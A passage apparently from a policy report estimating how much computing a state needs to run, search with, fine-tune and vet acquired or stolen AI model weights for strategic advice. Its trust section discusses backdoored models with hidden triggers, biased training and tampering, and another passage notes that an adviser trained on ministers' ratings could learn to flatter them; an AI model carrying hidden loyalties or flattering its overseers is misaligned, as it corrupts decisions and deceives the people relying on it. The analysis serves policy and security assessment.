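Longer reasoning has a similarly mixed record. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites earlier findings that one long chain of reasoning can beat many short ones on some problems, but that continued reasoning can also stop helping or make answers worse. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) tested one mid-sized model on professional examinations for teachers, with its reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved its marks in 18 of 20 groups of questions. In the other two, which tested judgement about teaching rather than knowledge of a subject, marks fell by about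 two points although the model wrote thousands of extra characters. Marks in a third group, on teaching principles, rose by only 0.9 points. A larger model might do better, but the pattern is discouraging for work that is mostly judgement.

War games have no score for large-scale search to improve. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models on thousands of variants of 151 expert-written scenarios, asking each variant five times. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models. Asking 10,000 times would measure each model's tendency precisely, but it would not show whether 8% or 23% was closer to the right advice.

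Simulated crises have the same weakness. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crises against one another. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won three-quarters of those with one. No model ever backed down completely, even under severe pressure. Real leaders sometimes do, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A government that used these models to play its opponent could simulate a million crises and never see the opponent back down completely.

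### How far the advantage carries over to statecraft

Strategic advice gets slow and ambiguous feedback. If a government threatens retaliation and no attack follows, the threat may have worked or the other side may never have planned to attack. The government also sees only the result of the plan it chose. Extra candidate plans therefore help only as far as someone can rank them without waiting for the outcome.

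The table roughly estimates how much the ranking matters, assuming that the quality of the model's plans follows a bell curve and that the government adopts whichever plan its verifier scores highest. It gives the expected quality of that plan in standard deviations above the average. A correlation of 0.3 means that the verifier's scores are only weakly related to the plans' real quality.

| Plans compared | Perfect verifier | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.3 |
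|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

A government with ten plans and a perfect verifier does as well as one with a million plans and a weak verifier. If both have the same weak verifier, the side with 100,000 times as many plans gains one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average plan and one better than five out of six. That is a real advantage, but it is small for 100,000 times the computing power and far from the near-certain victory that Hex would suggest.

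The calculation probably overstates the benefit of search, because it treats the verifier's errors as random. If a verifier consistently overrates bold plans, a larger search will find bolder plans, much as the unrestrained version of Ataraxos found moves that worked only against itself.

A government may not need a perfect verifier, however, if it can combine several partial ones. Forecasting records are the most promising of these. A plan for sanctions might depend on whether a neutral bank stops handling payments within a month and whether the target's currency reserves last through the winter. A system with a good record on such questions can compare plans by how likely their steps are to work.

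Researchers are already building tools for this. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has agents forecast past events without seeing the outcomes or the betting odds. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained on scored forecasts made more accurate predictions on 965 new questions. Such work takes a moderate amount of computing power. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a project with about 52,000 training questions that used 20,000 H100-hours in all, or a little over a week on 100 chips.

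However, most of the questions in these records are about what will happen, while a leader wants to know what would happen under each of several plans. The leader never learns what would have happened under the rejected plans. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and commodity prices could still be wrong about how a rival would respond to a blockade that nobody has tried.

Another partial check is to compare the simulation with history. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, compares the models' moves with a database of how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Such a comparison could reveal, for example, that a simulated leader never backs down. But it only tests whether the simulation resembles the past, and a government wants to know more than that. There are also few past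 crises of any one kind, and the model has probably read about all of them.

Logical consistency is easier to test but less informative. For example, the probability that a candidate wins by at least five points can't be higher than the probability that the same candidate wins by at least one. Yuan and colleagues found that adjusting a set of forecasts until they were consistent reduced the error by only 2.8%.

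Some parts of a plan can be checked reliably. Software can calculate whether a fleet has enough fuel to reach a strait by Thursday, and a lawyer can check whether a clause contradicts an existing treaty. It is much harder to check whether the fleet should be sent at all. The side with more chips should have a larger advantage in the parts that can be checked reliably, and also in finding flaws in an opponent's computer systems, because an attempted break-in either succeeds or fails.

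More chips also do little to help a government predict the advice its rival is getting. A few dozen runs of the shared model, which eight servers can easily handle, would show which options it tends to recommend. Neither side has the secret reports that the other feeds to its model, and those reports affect the answer.

The objection is therefore right that, with equally good model weights and verifiers, the side with more chips should get somewhat better advice. A better verifier could outweigh a large difference in chips. Building one takes good intelligence, forecasting records and experienced officials who can recognise a bad plan. But a rich government can invest in those too, so the side with fewer chips can't count on having the better verifier.

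### Ten thousand simulated crises

An ambitious programme of simulation shows what large-scale search might cost. Suppose a government wants 10,000 simulated crises, each with 10 actors and 200 turns, and each actor writes 5,000 tokens a turn:

10,000 × 200 × 10 × 5,000 = 100 billion output tokens

This allowance is generous. The models in Payne's tournament wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or about 1,600 tokens per player per turn. The whole tournament came to about a million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the number allowed here. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that a small model could play a complete game of Diplomacy, a much simpler simulation, for about $1.

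An H20 server running DeepSeek-V4-Pro for many users at once produces about 400 million tokens a day. The 10,000 crises would therefore take about 250 servers (2,000 chips) for a day, or 25 servers (200 chips) for ten days. Even 2,000 chips is only about 0.13% of the H20s that China bought legally.

The number of runs can vary enormously. To show roughly how much extra runs help, the last column of the next table assumes that a plan ends in war in 20% of the simulated crises and gives the typical error in that figure from chance alone.

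| Simulated crises | Output tokens | H20 servers for one day | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 billion | 2.5 | 4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 10 billion | 25 | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 100 billion | 250 | 0.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10 trillion | 25,000 | 0.04 points |

The first hundred runs are the most valuable because they would show whether a plan leads to war about one time in five or one time in fifty. Going from 10,000 runs to a million reduces the sampling error from 0.4 percentage points to 0.04, but it does not reduce errors in the simulation itself. Those errors can be large enough to make a tenth of a point meaningless. In Payne's tournament, adding a deadline changed one model's win rate by 67 percentage points and another's by 75.

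A better reason for simulating thousands of crises is to look for rare disasters. If a plan has a one in a thousand chance of setting off an accidental nuclear exchange, the exchange would probably not occur in 100 runs but would occur about ten times in 10,000. An official could read those ten runs and judge whether the sequence of events was believable, which is much easier than imagining it from nothing. The side with fewer chips would miss some of these warnings, but could recover some of them by starting some runs from dangerous situations its staff had already thought of.

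The estimate of 250 servers could be too low because it uses a speed measured with short records, and a crisis record grows with every turn. At the speed LMSYS measured with four long conversations on each chip, the same job would take about 680 servers for a day. Reading the other actors' moves would add 27 to 65 servers if the ten actors together made 1,000 tokens public each turn.

A larger model would need far more hardware. If it needed 11 to 58 times as much as V4-Pro, as estimates for today's best models suggest, 10,000 crises in a day would take 22,000 to 116,000 H20s. The high end is about 8% of China's legal purchases. China could find that many chips for a day, with considerable disruption to its companies, but a small sanctioned state could not.

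Search also increases the value of faster chips. Brown and colleagues note that repeated sampling suits large batches. Simulations do too, so both can use the B300's extra arithmetic speed, which makes little difference when one minister is waiting for an answer. A rule based on arithmetic speed therefore fits large-scale search much better than it fits ordinary questions.

Counts of scenarios can be as misleading as counts of users. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters report, describes a system at Xi'an Technological University that runs on a DeepSeek model. The researchers say it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which Reuters could not verify. Writing even 500 tokens on each scenario in that time would have required about 22 H20 servers at V4-Pro's speed. The 10,000 crises in the case above take 10 million tokens each, 20,000 times as many.

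### When a delay of ten days matters

A government with 25 servers instead of 250 gets its results in ten days instead of one. The delay is harmless for most strategic questions, because officials spend months on a defence review or a trade negotiation and can request the simulations at the start. Even the eight servers that handle the leaders' busiest hour could finish all 10,000 simulated crises on their own in about seven weeks, if they were free for two-thirds of each day.

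Ten days is too long in an acute crisis. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval quarantine on the 22nd. Simulations started on the first day would have finished four days after the announcement. But with 25 servers, his staff would have had about a thousand results after one day, enough to compare a few main options. They could also have simulated likely crises in advance and kept the results, although real events would soon have differed from anything they had simulated.

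Extra chips can't remove the delay entirely, because each turn can't start until the one before it ends. When many users share the servers, each actor gets about 36 tokens a second and takes 139 seconds to write 5,000 tokens. Two hundred turns take almost eight hours, even if all ten actors write at the same time. A government with spare chips could give every actor its own server and finish in about an hour, but that would use roughly 17 times as many server-hours per crisis.

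More chips therefore help most when the situation changes within hours and each change makes the earlier simulations obsolete. In a naval battle, a run on the banks or an exchange of cyberattacks, the side with more chips could start again after every move while its rival was still working through the last one. The rival's best response would be to shorten its simulations. Cutting each crisis from 200 turns to 20 would take a tenth of the computing and reduce the eight hours to about 46 minutes, and the last 180 turns are the ones a simulation is least likely to get right.

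## Costing the adaptation of acquired weights by fine-tuning

The estimates so far assume that the rival runs the acquired model unchanged, but a government might want to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is a form of training, which chip controls were meant to limit, so the small chip counts for running the model may not apply.

A state may want to change a model for several reasons. The model may write the country's language badly or contain little information about its military doctrine, and it was not trained on the government's secret archives. It may describe the ruling party's history in terms that officials can't accept. It may also refuse to help plan a strike, or give answers that favour the country that made it.

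### What the model can simply read

Giving the model documents and instructions along with a question meets many of these needs without training. On a server of H200s, DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in vLLM can take in up to 800,000 tokens at once, or about 600,000 words. That is enough for a doctrine manual, a guide to the party line and a good deal of history. An H20 server could process that much text in about a minute and a half and keep the results for later questions, though an input that long takes up most of the server's spare memory. For a larger archive, the model can search and read only what is relevant.

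Keeping secret material in documents that the system consults is also safer than training a model on it. The system can withhold a file from an official who isn't cleared to see it, and staff can replace the file when it goes out of date. A model trained on the whole archive might reveal any part of it to any user, and staff couldn't easily remove one report from the weights.

Instructions work less well against habits that the developer trained into the model. Telling a model to stop refusing requests may fail, and telling it to be loyal doesn't show that it is. It is also hard to teach a model a language it barely knows by giving it documents. These problems are the better reasons for fine-tuning, which has three main levels.

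### Low-rank adaptation

A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves each original matrix *W* alone and trains two much thinner ones, *B* and *A*, whose product the software adds to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *γBA*

Here *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. A 7,000-by-7,000 matrix has 49 million numbers. If *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows (a *rank* of 32), together they have 448,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

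Training takes extra memory for every number it changes, so changing only a few saves a lot of memory. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), low-rank adaptation, which changes few numbers, needs only slightly more hardware than running the model, while training all the weights usually needs about ten times as many chips as running it. Low-rank adaptation also takes about a third less arithmetic than training all the weights, roughly 4*N* operations per token instead of 6*N* for a model with *N* active parameters.

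Fine-tuning V4-Pro on a billion tokens of a government's doctrine and old memos would take about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Training software often keeps the weights at two bytes each, or 3.2 terabytes, which fits on four H20 servers with some memory to spare. If the servers' 32 chips reached a third of their peak 16-bit speed, the job would take about a day and a half.

Fine-tuning may be possible with less hardware. SphereLab, a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has published Orbit, a program for this kind of work. In *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, xyzlabs reports that Orbit can train a model with about a trillion parameters on one server of eight Nvidia B200s, and that the group has also used it on V4-Pro. These savings depend on the software working as expected. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training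 Off the Ground* describes a "secretly-8-bit" memory bug in a library meant for four-bit training, which kept a second, rearranged copy of each weight.

Low-rank adaptation takes less computing power than full fine-tuning and works about as well for most purposes. Thinking Machines found no difference between the two on small and medium-sized datasets. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in which low-rank adaptation matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when training on human feedback.

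Training only added matrices falls behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets, because the matrices can store only a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines cites research suggesting that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and estimates that ordinary text carries about one bit per token. The largest set of matrices it lists for an 8-billion-parameter model has 0.7 billion parameters, which could memorise at most about 1.4 billion tokens. A much larger model can take larger matrices, so a ministry's archive would probably fit, but the method might not work well for teaching a new language from tens of billions of tokens.

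A server can also hold several sets of added matrices and switch between them. The general staff and the finance ministry could each have their own version of the adviser while sharing one copy of the original weights.

### Training all the weights

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A common arrangement stores 16 bytes for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 for its *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change
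- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 for two running averages that keep the changes steady

For V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, this comes to about 26 terabytes, which would fill 182 chips with 141 GB each. Holding it would take 23 eight-chip servers, or 184 chips, before counting any working memory. At a third of peak speed, those chips would process a billion tokens in about nine hours.

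Fine-tuning can require a lot of working memory. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, trained all the weights of a Chinese model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. At about 100,000 tokens per chip, one step of the calculation would have taken more than 100 GB on every chip, so they rewrote it to save about 90 GB.

They also kept only the 2-byte weights permanently on the chips and moved most of the rest to the servers' ordinary memory, at about 8 bytes per parameter. For V4-Pro that would mean 3.2 terabytes on the chips and about 13 in ordinary memory. Seven servers with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory each could hold it all. A state short of chips might therefore manage with 60 to 100 instead of 180 or more, if it accepted slower training.

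Chinese chips can also do this work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes full fine-tuning of V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C. The engineers started with published software that ran at 11.7% of the chips' peak speed and improved it to reach 34.2%. Huawei's 384-chip machine has about 49 terabytes of fast memory, nearly twice what the 16-byte arrangement needs. At 34% of its peak speed, the machine could train on a billion tokens in about 50 minutes.

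That result shows that a Chinese institute could retrain one of the largest published models without smuggled Nvidia chips, so it matters more for the controls than any count of those chips.

Engineering skill may be scarcer than chips at this level. Feng and Bertoncini found that part of their software was using outdated values after each update, which silently corrupted the model's output. They could study the model's published design to find the cause, but a state working on stolen weights might have no documentation and nobody to ask.

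### Reinforcement learning

The two methods above determine which weights change. *Reinforcement learning* is a way of deciding how to change them, and can use either method. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose a right answer to a mathematics problem scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, and each attempt might count by its difference from that average, which is +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem.

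The best-documented large case is DeepSeek's R1, the model that Dongguan's government runs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in Nature, DeepSeek used 512 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. An experimental model called R1-Zero took 198 hours to train, and R1 took about 80. Including the preparation of training examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

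CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared the US$294,000 with the much larger figures reported for American models. That sum excludes training the base model, which took about 2.66 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. The smaller figure is still the relevant one for a rival that already has good weights, because it doesn't need to train a base model.

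Most of the time in a run like this goes to generating attempted answers. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, they totaled 53 billion, about half as many as the 10,000 simulated crises in the previous section. At a third of the chips' peak speed, updating the weights on that text would have taken only about 19 of the run's 198 hours. The chip time needed is therefore close to that of large-scale inference, at least on chips with fast arithmetic.

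IFP, an American think tank, used this point in 2025 to argue for restricting the H20, which it said was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The argument is mostly right, but the H20's slow arithmetic matters when the weights are updated. The updating that took the H800s 19 hours would take 512 H20s about 129 hours. If the H20s generated attempts as fast as the H800s did, training R1-Zero would have taken about 13 days instead of 8. The five-day delay would hardly be an obstacle for a government, though it would be a nuisance for a company racing its competitors.

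More recent runs have used far fewer chip-hours. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a test on the model that Feng and Bertoncini trained, but with low-rank adaptation. KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* describes an earlier low-rank run on a smaller model in the same series.

| Run | Model and method | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
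| DeepSeek, 2025 | R1, 671 billion parameters, all weights | 512 H800s, 278 hours | 79.8% on a mathematics contest, against 39.2% for DeepSeek's V3 |
| Mind Lab, December 2025 | Kimi K2, 1 trillion, low-rank | 64 H800s | Reportedly close to full training for about a tenth of the resources |
| LMSYS, July 2026 | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion, low-rank | 64 GB300s, 12 hours | From 43.3% to 76.7% on the same contest |
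| Feng and Bertoncini, August 2026 | Kimi K3, all weights | Less than a day | Matched a much smaller model's result after several days of training |

LMSYS's run took 768 chip-hours, about 0.5% of DeepSeek's total. The model went from 13 right answers to 23, but the contest has only 30 problems. The model also had to finish each solution within 4,096 tokens, and a correct solution that ran over counted as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from writing shorter solutions instead of better ones.

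The model generated at most about 16 million tokens of attempts in those 12 hours, fewer than the 20 million that workload A's leaders receive in a day. The run was a demonstration on the day of the model's release, and each of its 60 steps took about 12 minutes. Most of that time probably went on swapping the training and text-generation software in and out of the chips' memory, so better software could cut the computing time of such runs further.

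### How far more chips improve the result

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance grows with computing power. They spent more than 400,000 hours of GB200 time, including one run of 100,000 hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> ÷ *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

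*C* is the computing power used, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For the method that Khatri and colleagues recommend, *B* was about 2. At that value, twice *C*<sub>mid</sub> gives 80% of the gain, and ten times gives 99%. A state with a fifth of its rival's chips could therefore get 80% of the gain when the rival gets 99%, and could close most of that gap by training for longer.

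The possible gain depended on the method. Using more precise numbers in the last step of the model's calculation raised the highest achievable score from 0.52 to 0.61. Anyone can now copy that improvement without repeating the experiments, which used most of the 400,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues could also predict the outcome of a long run from its first half, so a state could abandon a poor run early.

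A larger model reached a higher peak performance, and it surpassed the small model's best with a sixth of the training. A rival may therefore gain more from acquiring better weights than from further fine-tuning worse ones.

These curves come from mathematics problems and some programming tests, where a program can score every attempt. They are little help in estimating how far training would improve strategic advice.

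### What training could teach an adviser

*SLAI T-Rex* provides the closest measured case to government decisions. It trained models in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and dividing up scarce resources. Software can check whether a proposed plan is valid, so the engineers could produce 10,000 reliable training examples. Training raised V4-Pro's average score from 70.2% to 77.3%. That improvement would be useful to a general staff planning how to move three divisions over two railway lines, but it has little bearing on whether to move them.

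Very little data exists for training a model to make the larger decision. Thinking Machines estimates that common reinforcement learning methods gain about one bit of information from each scored attempt, so R1-Zero's training could draw on about 5.3 million bits. If a government had good records of 500 past crises and could say whether each decision turned out well, it would have about 500 bits. More chips can't add to that, because nobody knows how the rejected options would have turned out.

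A government could ask officials to rate the model's memos, train a second model to predict their ratings, and use those predictions as the reward when fine-tuning the first. The memos' scores could then rise without the model necessarily knowing more. When DeepSeek trained R1 using a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. An adviser trained on ministers' ratings could learn to tell them what they like to hear, and other people would probably notice before the ministers did.

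Training the adviser on past memos is easier, and a rival could do it on a few servers. This would help with drafting, because the adviser would learn the government's formats, vocabulary and habits of argument, including bad habits.

Political training could make the advice slightly worse. DeepSeek tried rewarding a small model for reasoning in one language instead of mixing several. Readers found the result easier to follow, and mathematics scores stayed about the same, but programming scores fell a little. A reward for ideological correctness might reduce performance more, since it would affect the adviser's conclusions as well as its writing.

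Reinforcement learning suits forecasting better, because forecasts can eventually be scored against events. The forecasting project described earlier used about a seventh of DeepSeek's total chip-hours, so a rival could repeat it every few months with new questions.

### Whether the state can trust the model

A government that steals a model, or downloads one from a foreign company, can't tell from the weights what the developer taught it. The developer may have trained it to favour one country's interests. Someone could also have altered the file before the government got it, perhaps knowing it would be stolen.

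If the developer published the model, the government can compare its file with copies from other sources. A match rules out later tampering but doesn't show what the developer did to the model before publishing it. For an unpublished model, there may be no second copy to compare.

Testing can find a general bias with a moderate amount of computing. Officials could describe a dispute twice, swapping only the names of the countries, and count how often the model recommends a concession. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about 10,000 answers to each version. At 20,000 tokens an answer, that is 400 million tokens, which one H20 server can generate in a day. A hundred such tests would take workload A's eight servers about two weeks if they did nothing else. Officials would still have to interpret the results, since there can be good reasons for a model to treat two real countries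 differently.

Hidden triggers are much harder to find. A model could behave well in every test and give bad advice only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and one server would take about 625 days to write 100 tokens in response to each. Doing the same for three-word phrases would take all 1.5 million of China's H20s more than five months. The trigger could also be a date, a minister's name or a kind of crisis, and the testers would have to recognise the bad advice when it appeared.

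Retraining may not remove the problem either. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments on models trained first for safety and then for helpfulness, and suggests that effects of the safety training can survive. The runs took only about 20 chip-hours each, so a government could do similar experiments on small models. But developers do safety training openly, and a deliberately hidden loyalty might be harder to remove.

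The choice of method could also matter, because Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that low-rank and full training leave weights with very different structures. Two versions of a model trained by these two methods may therefore score equally on a test of doctrine but differ in other ways. A cautious government would have to repeat its trust tests after every round of fine-tuning.

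A more practical safeguard is to put important questions to a second model from an unrelated developer and have officials examine any disagreements. This roughly doubles the hardware, from eight servers to sixteen. Comparing the answers would catch a bias that only one of the models had, though two models trained on much the same text may share mistakes. Some governments might still prefer a weaker model of their own for their most sensitive decisions, which would do them more harm than any shortage of chips.

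### Where the controls begin to matter

The table compares each level of fine-tuning with the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally. The last row uses Ord's estimate of about 10<sup>26</sup> operations for the later training of one Grok model and assumes the chips run at a third of their peak speed.

| Adaptation | H20s | Time | Share of the H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, a billion tokens | 32 | 1.5 days | 0.002% |
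| All weights, a billion tokens | 184 | 9 hours | 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1's | 512 | 18 days | 0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok's | 260,000 | 3 months | 17% |

The first three would barely affect China's supply, and they fall below the limits in the US rules. A separate rule bars exports of H20s for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which IFP calculates as a site with more than about 2,700 H20s. Even DeepSeek's 512 H800s total about 8 million TPP, two-thirds of the new threshold for rented chips.

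The difference between levels would matter to a small sanctioned state. With 64 smuggled H800s, it could do low-rank training in days. R1's full training wouldn't fit in those chips' memory, and even if low-rank adaptation solved that problem, the 147,000 chip-hours would take about three months.

Model size also affects whether controls matter. For a model ten times as large as V4-Pro, full fine-tuning needs about 1,800 chips for memory alone. Reinforcement learning on R1's scale would take about 6,800 H20s for 18 days, which is well over the supercomputer limit but less than 0.5% of China's H20s.

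Only the programme in the last row would force China to make a serious choice. It would tie up 260,000 chips for three months, taking them away from companies that are training and serving their own models. The true number could be higher, because chips run far below their peak speed while the model is writing attempts. About 39,000 H100s could do the same work, so faster chips would help a great deal. A programme of that size would take about as much computing power as training a successor to the acquired model.

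## Estimating how long acquired weights stay useful

A state might want a successor to an acquired model as it ages. After training ends, the model learns nothing new about the world on its own, and its ability stays fixed while developers elsewhere release better models. Search tools and new documents can supply much of the missing knowledge, but they can't bring the model's ability up to that of newer models.

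### Out-of-date knowledge

The training data of a model trained in early 2026 won't include the result of an election that autumn, so its advice on dealing with the new government might concern the wrong people. Staff can correct this by giving it the news. If they wrote 5,000 tokens a day, three months of news would come to about 450,000 tokens, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro could process in about a minute on an H20 server. A full year would be too long to process at once, so the system would have to search the older part. The effort is probably worthwhile, since access to news cut forecasting error by 72% in tests by Alur and colleagues.

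A model's patterns of reasoning are harder to update than the facts it uses. Suppose an alliance broke up after the model was trained. Even when given news of the break-up, the model might produce a plan that, several steps in, relies on the former allies defending each other, because nearly all its training text was based on that assumption. Fine-tuning on recent text could help, and low-rank adaptation takes so few chips that a government could repeat it every few months.

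### The same ability gets cheaper

Roodman found in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

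The acquired file doesn't shrink, however, so V4-Pro will still need 960 GB of memory in 2028. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score fell about six times as fast as the price of computing power, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the drop. Much of the rest probably comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones, and a state has to replace its weights to get that saving.

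Suitable replacements have appeared quickly so far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. A state that stole a leading model might therefore be able to download one that is equally good and much easier to run within a year or two.

The highest estimate for running one of today's top models for twenty leaders was about 2,000 H20s in the busiest hour. If the number of chips needed fell 13-fold a year, answers of the same quality would take about 150 chips after one year and 12 after two. If it fell 4.7-fold a year, they would take about 430 chips after one year and 90 after two. The slower rate is safer for planning, because companies can cut prices by accepting lower profits without using fewer chips.

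### The best models keep improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, adjusting for the difficulty of each. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By mid-November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had overtaken them.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blogger's analysis from the summer, estimates that OpenAI's scores were rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's were rising by 18 to 25, depending on whether the estimate includes Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners. Epoch AI says 8 points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At these rates, a model that was the best in the world when a rival stole it would be two or three such gaps behind a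 year later.

Chinese models show how AI that trails the leading models performs, and many states without their own AI industry would download them. The US government's centre for testing AI models (CAISI, 2026) compared the Chinese model V4-Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, including two that developers couldn't have trained on. The table lists its result alongside other estimates.

| Source | Models compared with the best available | Lag |
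|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models in early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity only, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4-Pro looked only about two months behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, but a percentage difference in scores doesn't convert easily into months.

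In cybersecurity the gap may be smaller. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, rejects the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, released five months earlier. Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 a cybersecurity score of 160 and Mythos Preview 165, so the two sources' estimates of the gap differ by only a month or two.

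All the figures in the table measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A government planning ahead needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which can be longer if the leader is speeding up. Scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview's general ability between 8 and 14 months after its release, with a central estimate of 11. Comparisons of public models also leave out any better models that companies keep for themselves.

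### Better than the opponent, or good enough

For much of the leaders' everyday work, ability beyond a certain level adds little. Once a model can summarise a stack of cables accurately, for example, a newer one can't do it much better. CAISI's results show the same pattern.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96 to 100% | 96 to 97% |
| PhD-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
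| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |

The two models are almost equal in the contests and far apart on the last two tests. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks hard enough for V4-Pro to fail half the time. A government whose questions resemble the first two rows would lose little by keeping V4-Pro for another year.

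Technology specialist Alvin Graylin similarly told the German broadcaster DW that 98% of business customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a 1 or 2% difference. A head of government would hardly notice the price, but the difference in quality may be just as small for routine questions. Using a model regularly may also matter more than having one that is a few months more advanced. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for keeping the largest possible lead, accepts that a state could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and more effectively.

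But for open-ended work, the "good enough" level may be higher than any current model can reach. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing an experiment and writing a short research article. Mantell and Stewart report that none reliably met the organisation's standards, all fell short on judgement, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If strategic advice is like this work, a state's ageing model could stay below the useful level while its opponent's next model exceeds that level.

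Having an older model than an opponent does the most harm when one side's gain is the other's loss. Computer security is the clearest case. Anthropic reports that with Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government whose older model can't find such flaws would leave them open to an opponent whose newer model can. Something similar could happen in a negotiation if only the newer model saw that a harmless-looking concession was harmful. An older model would matter much less for pension reform, where no opponent is trying to exploit the mistakes.

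Acquired weights could therefore stay useful for years in reading, drafting and much domestic policy, but lose much of their value within a year in cyber conflict. Crisis diplomacy probably falls somewhere in between. CAISI's evaluation has no benchmark for strategic advice, so it doesn't measure how much a diplomat would gain from a model eight months newer.

### Getting newer weights

A state can replace old weights with newer ones without training a model. A state that relies on published models can download each new release, and one that stole its first model can try to steal a newer one, though each attempt risks getting caught and the developer may have improved its security.

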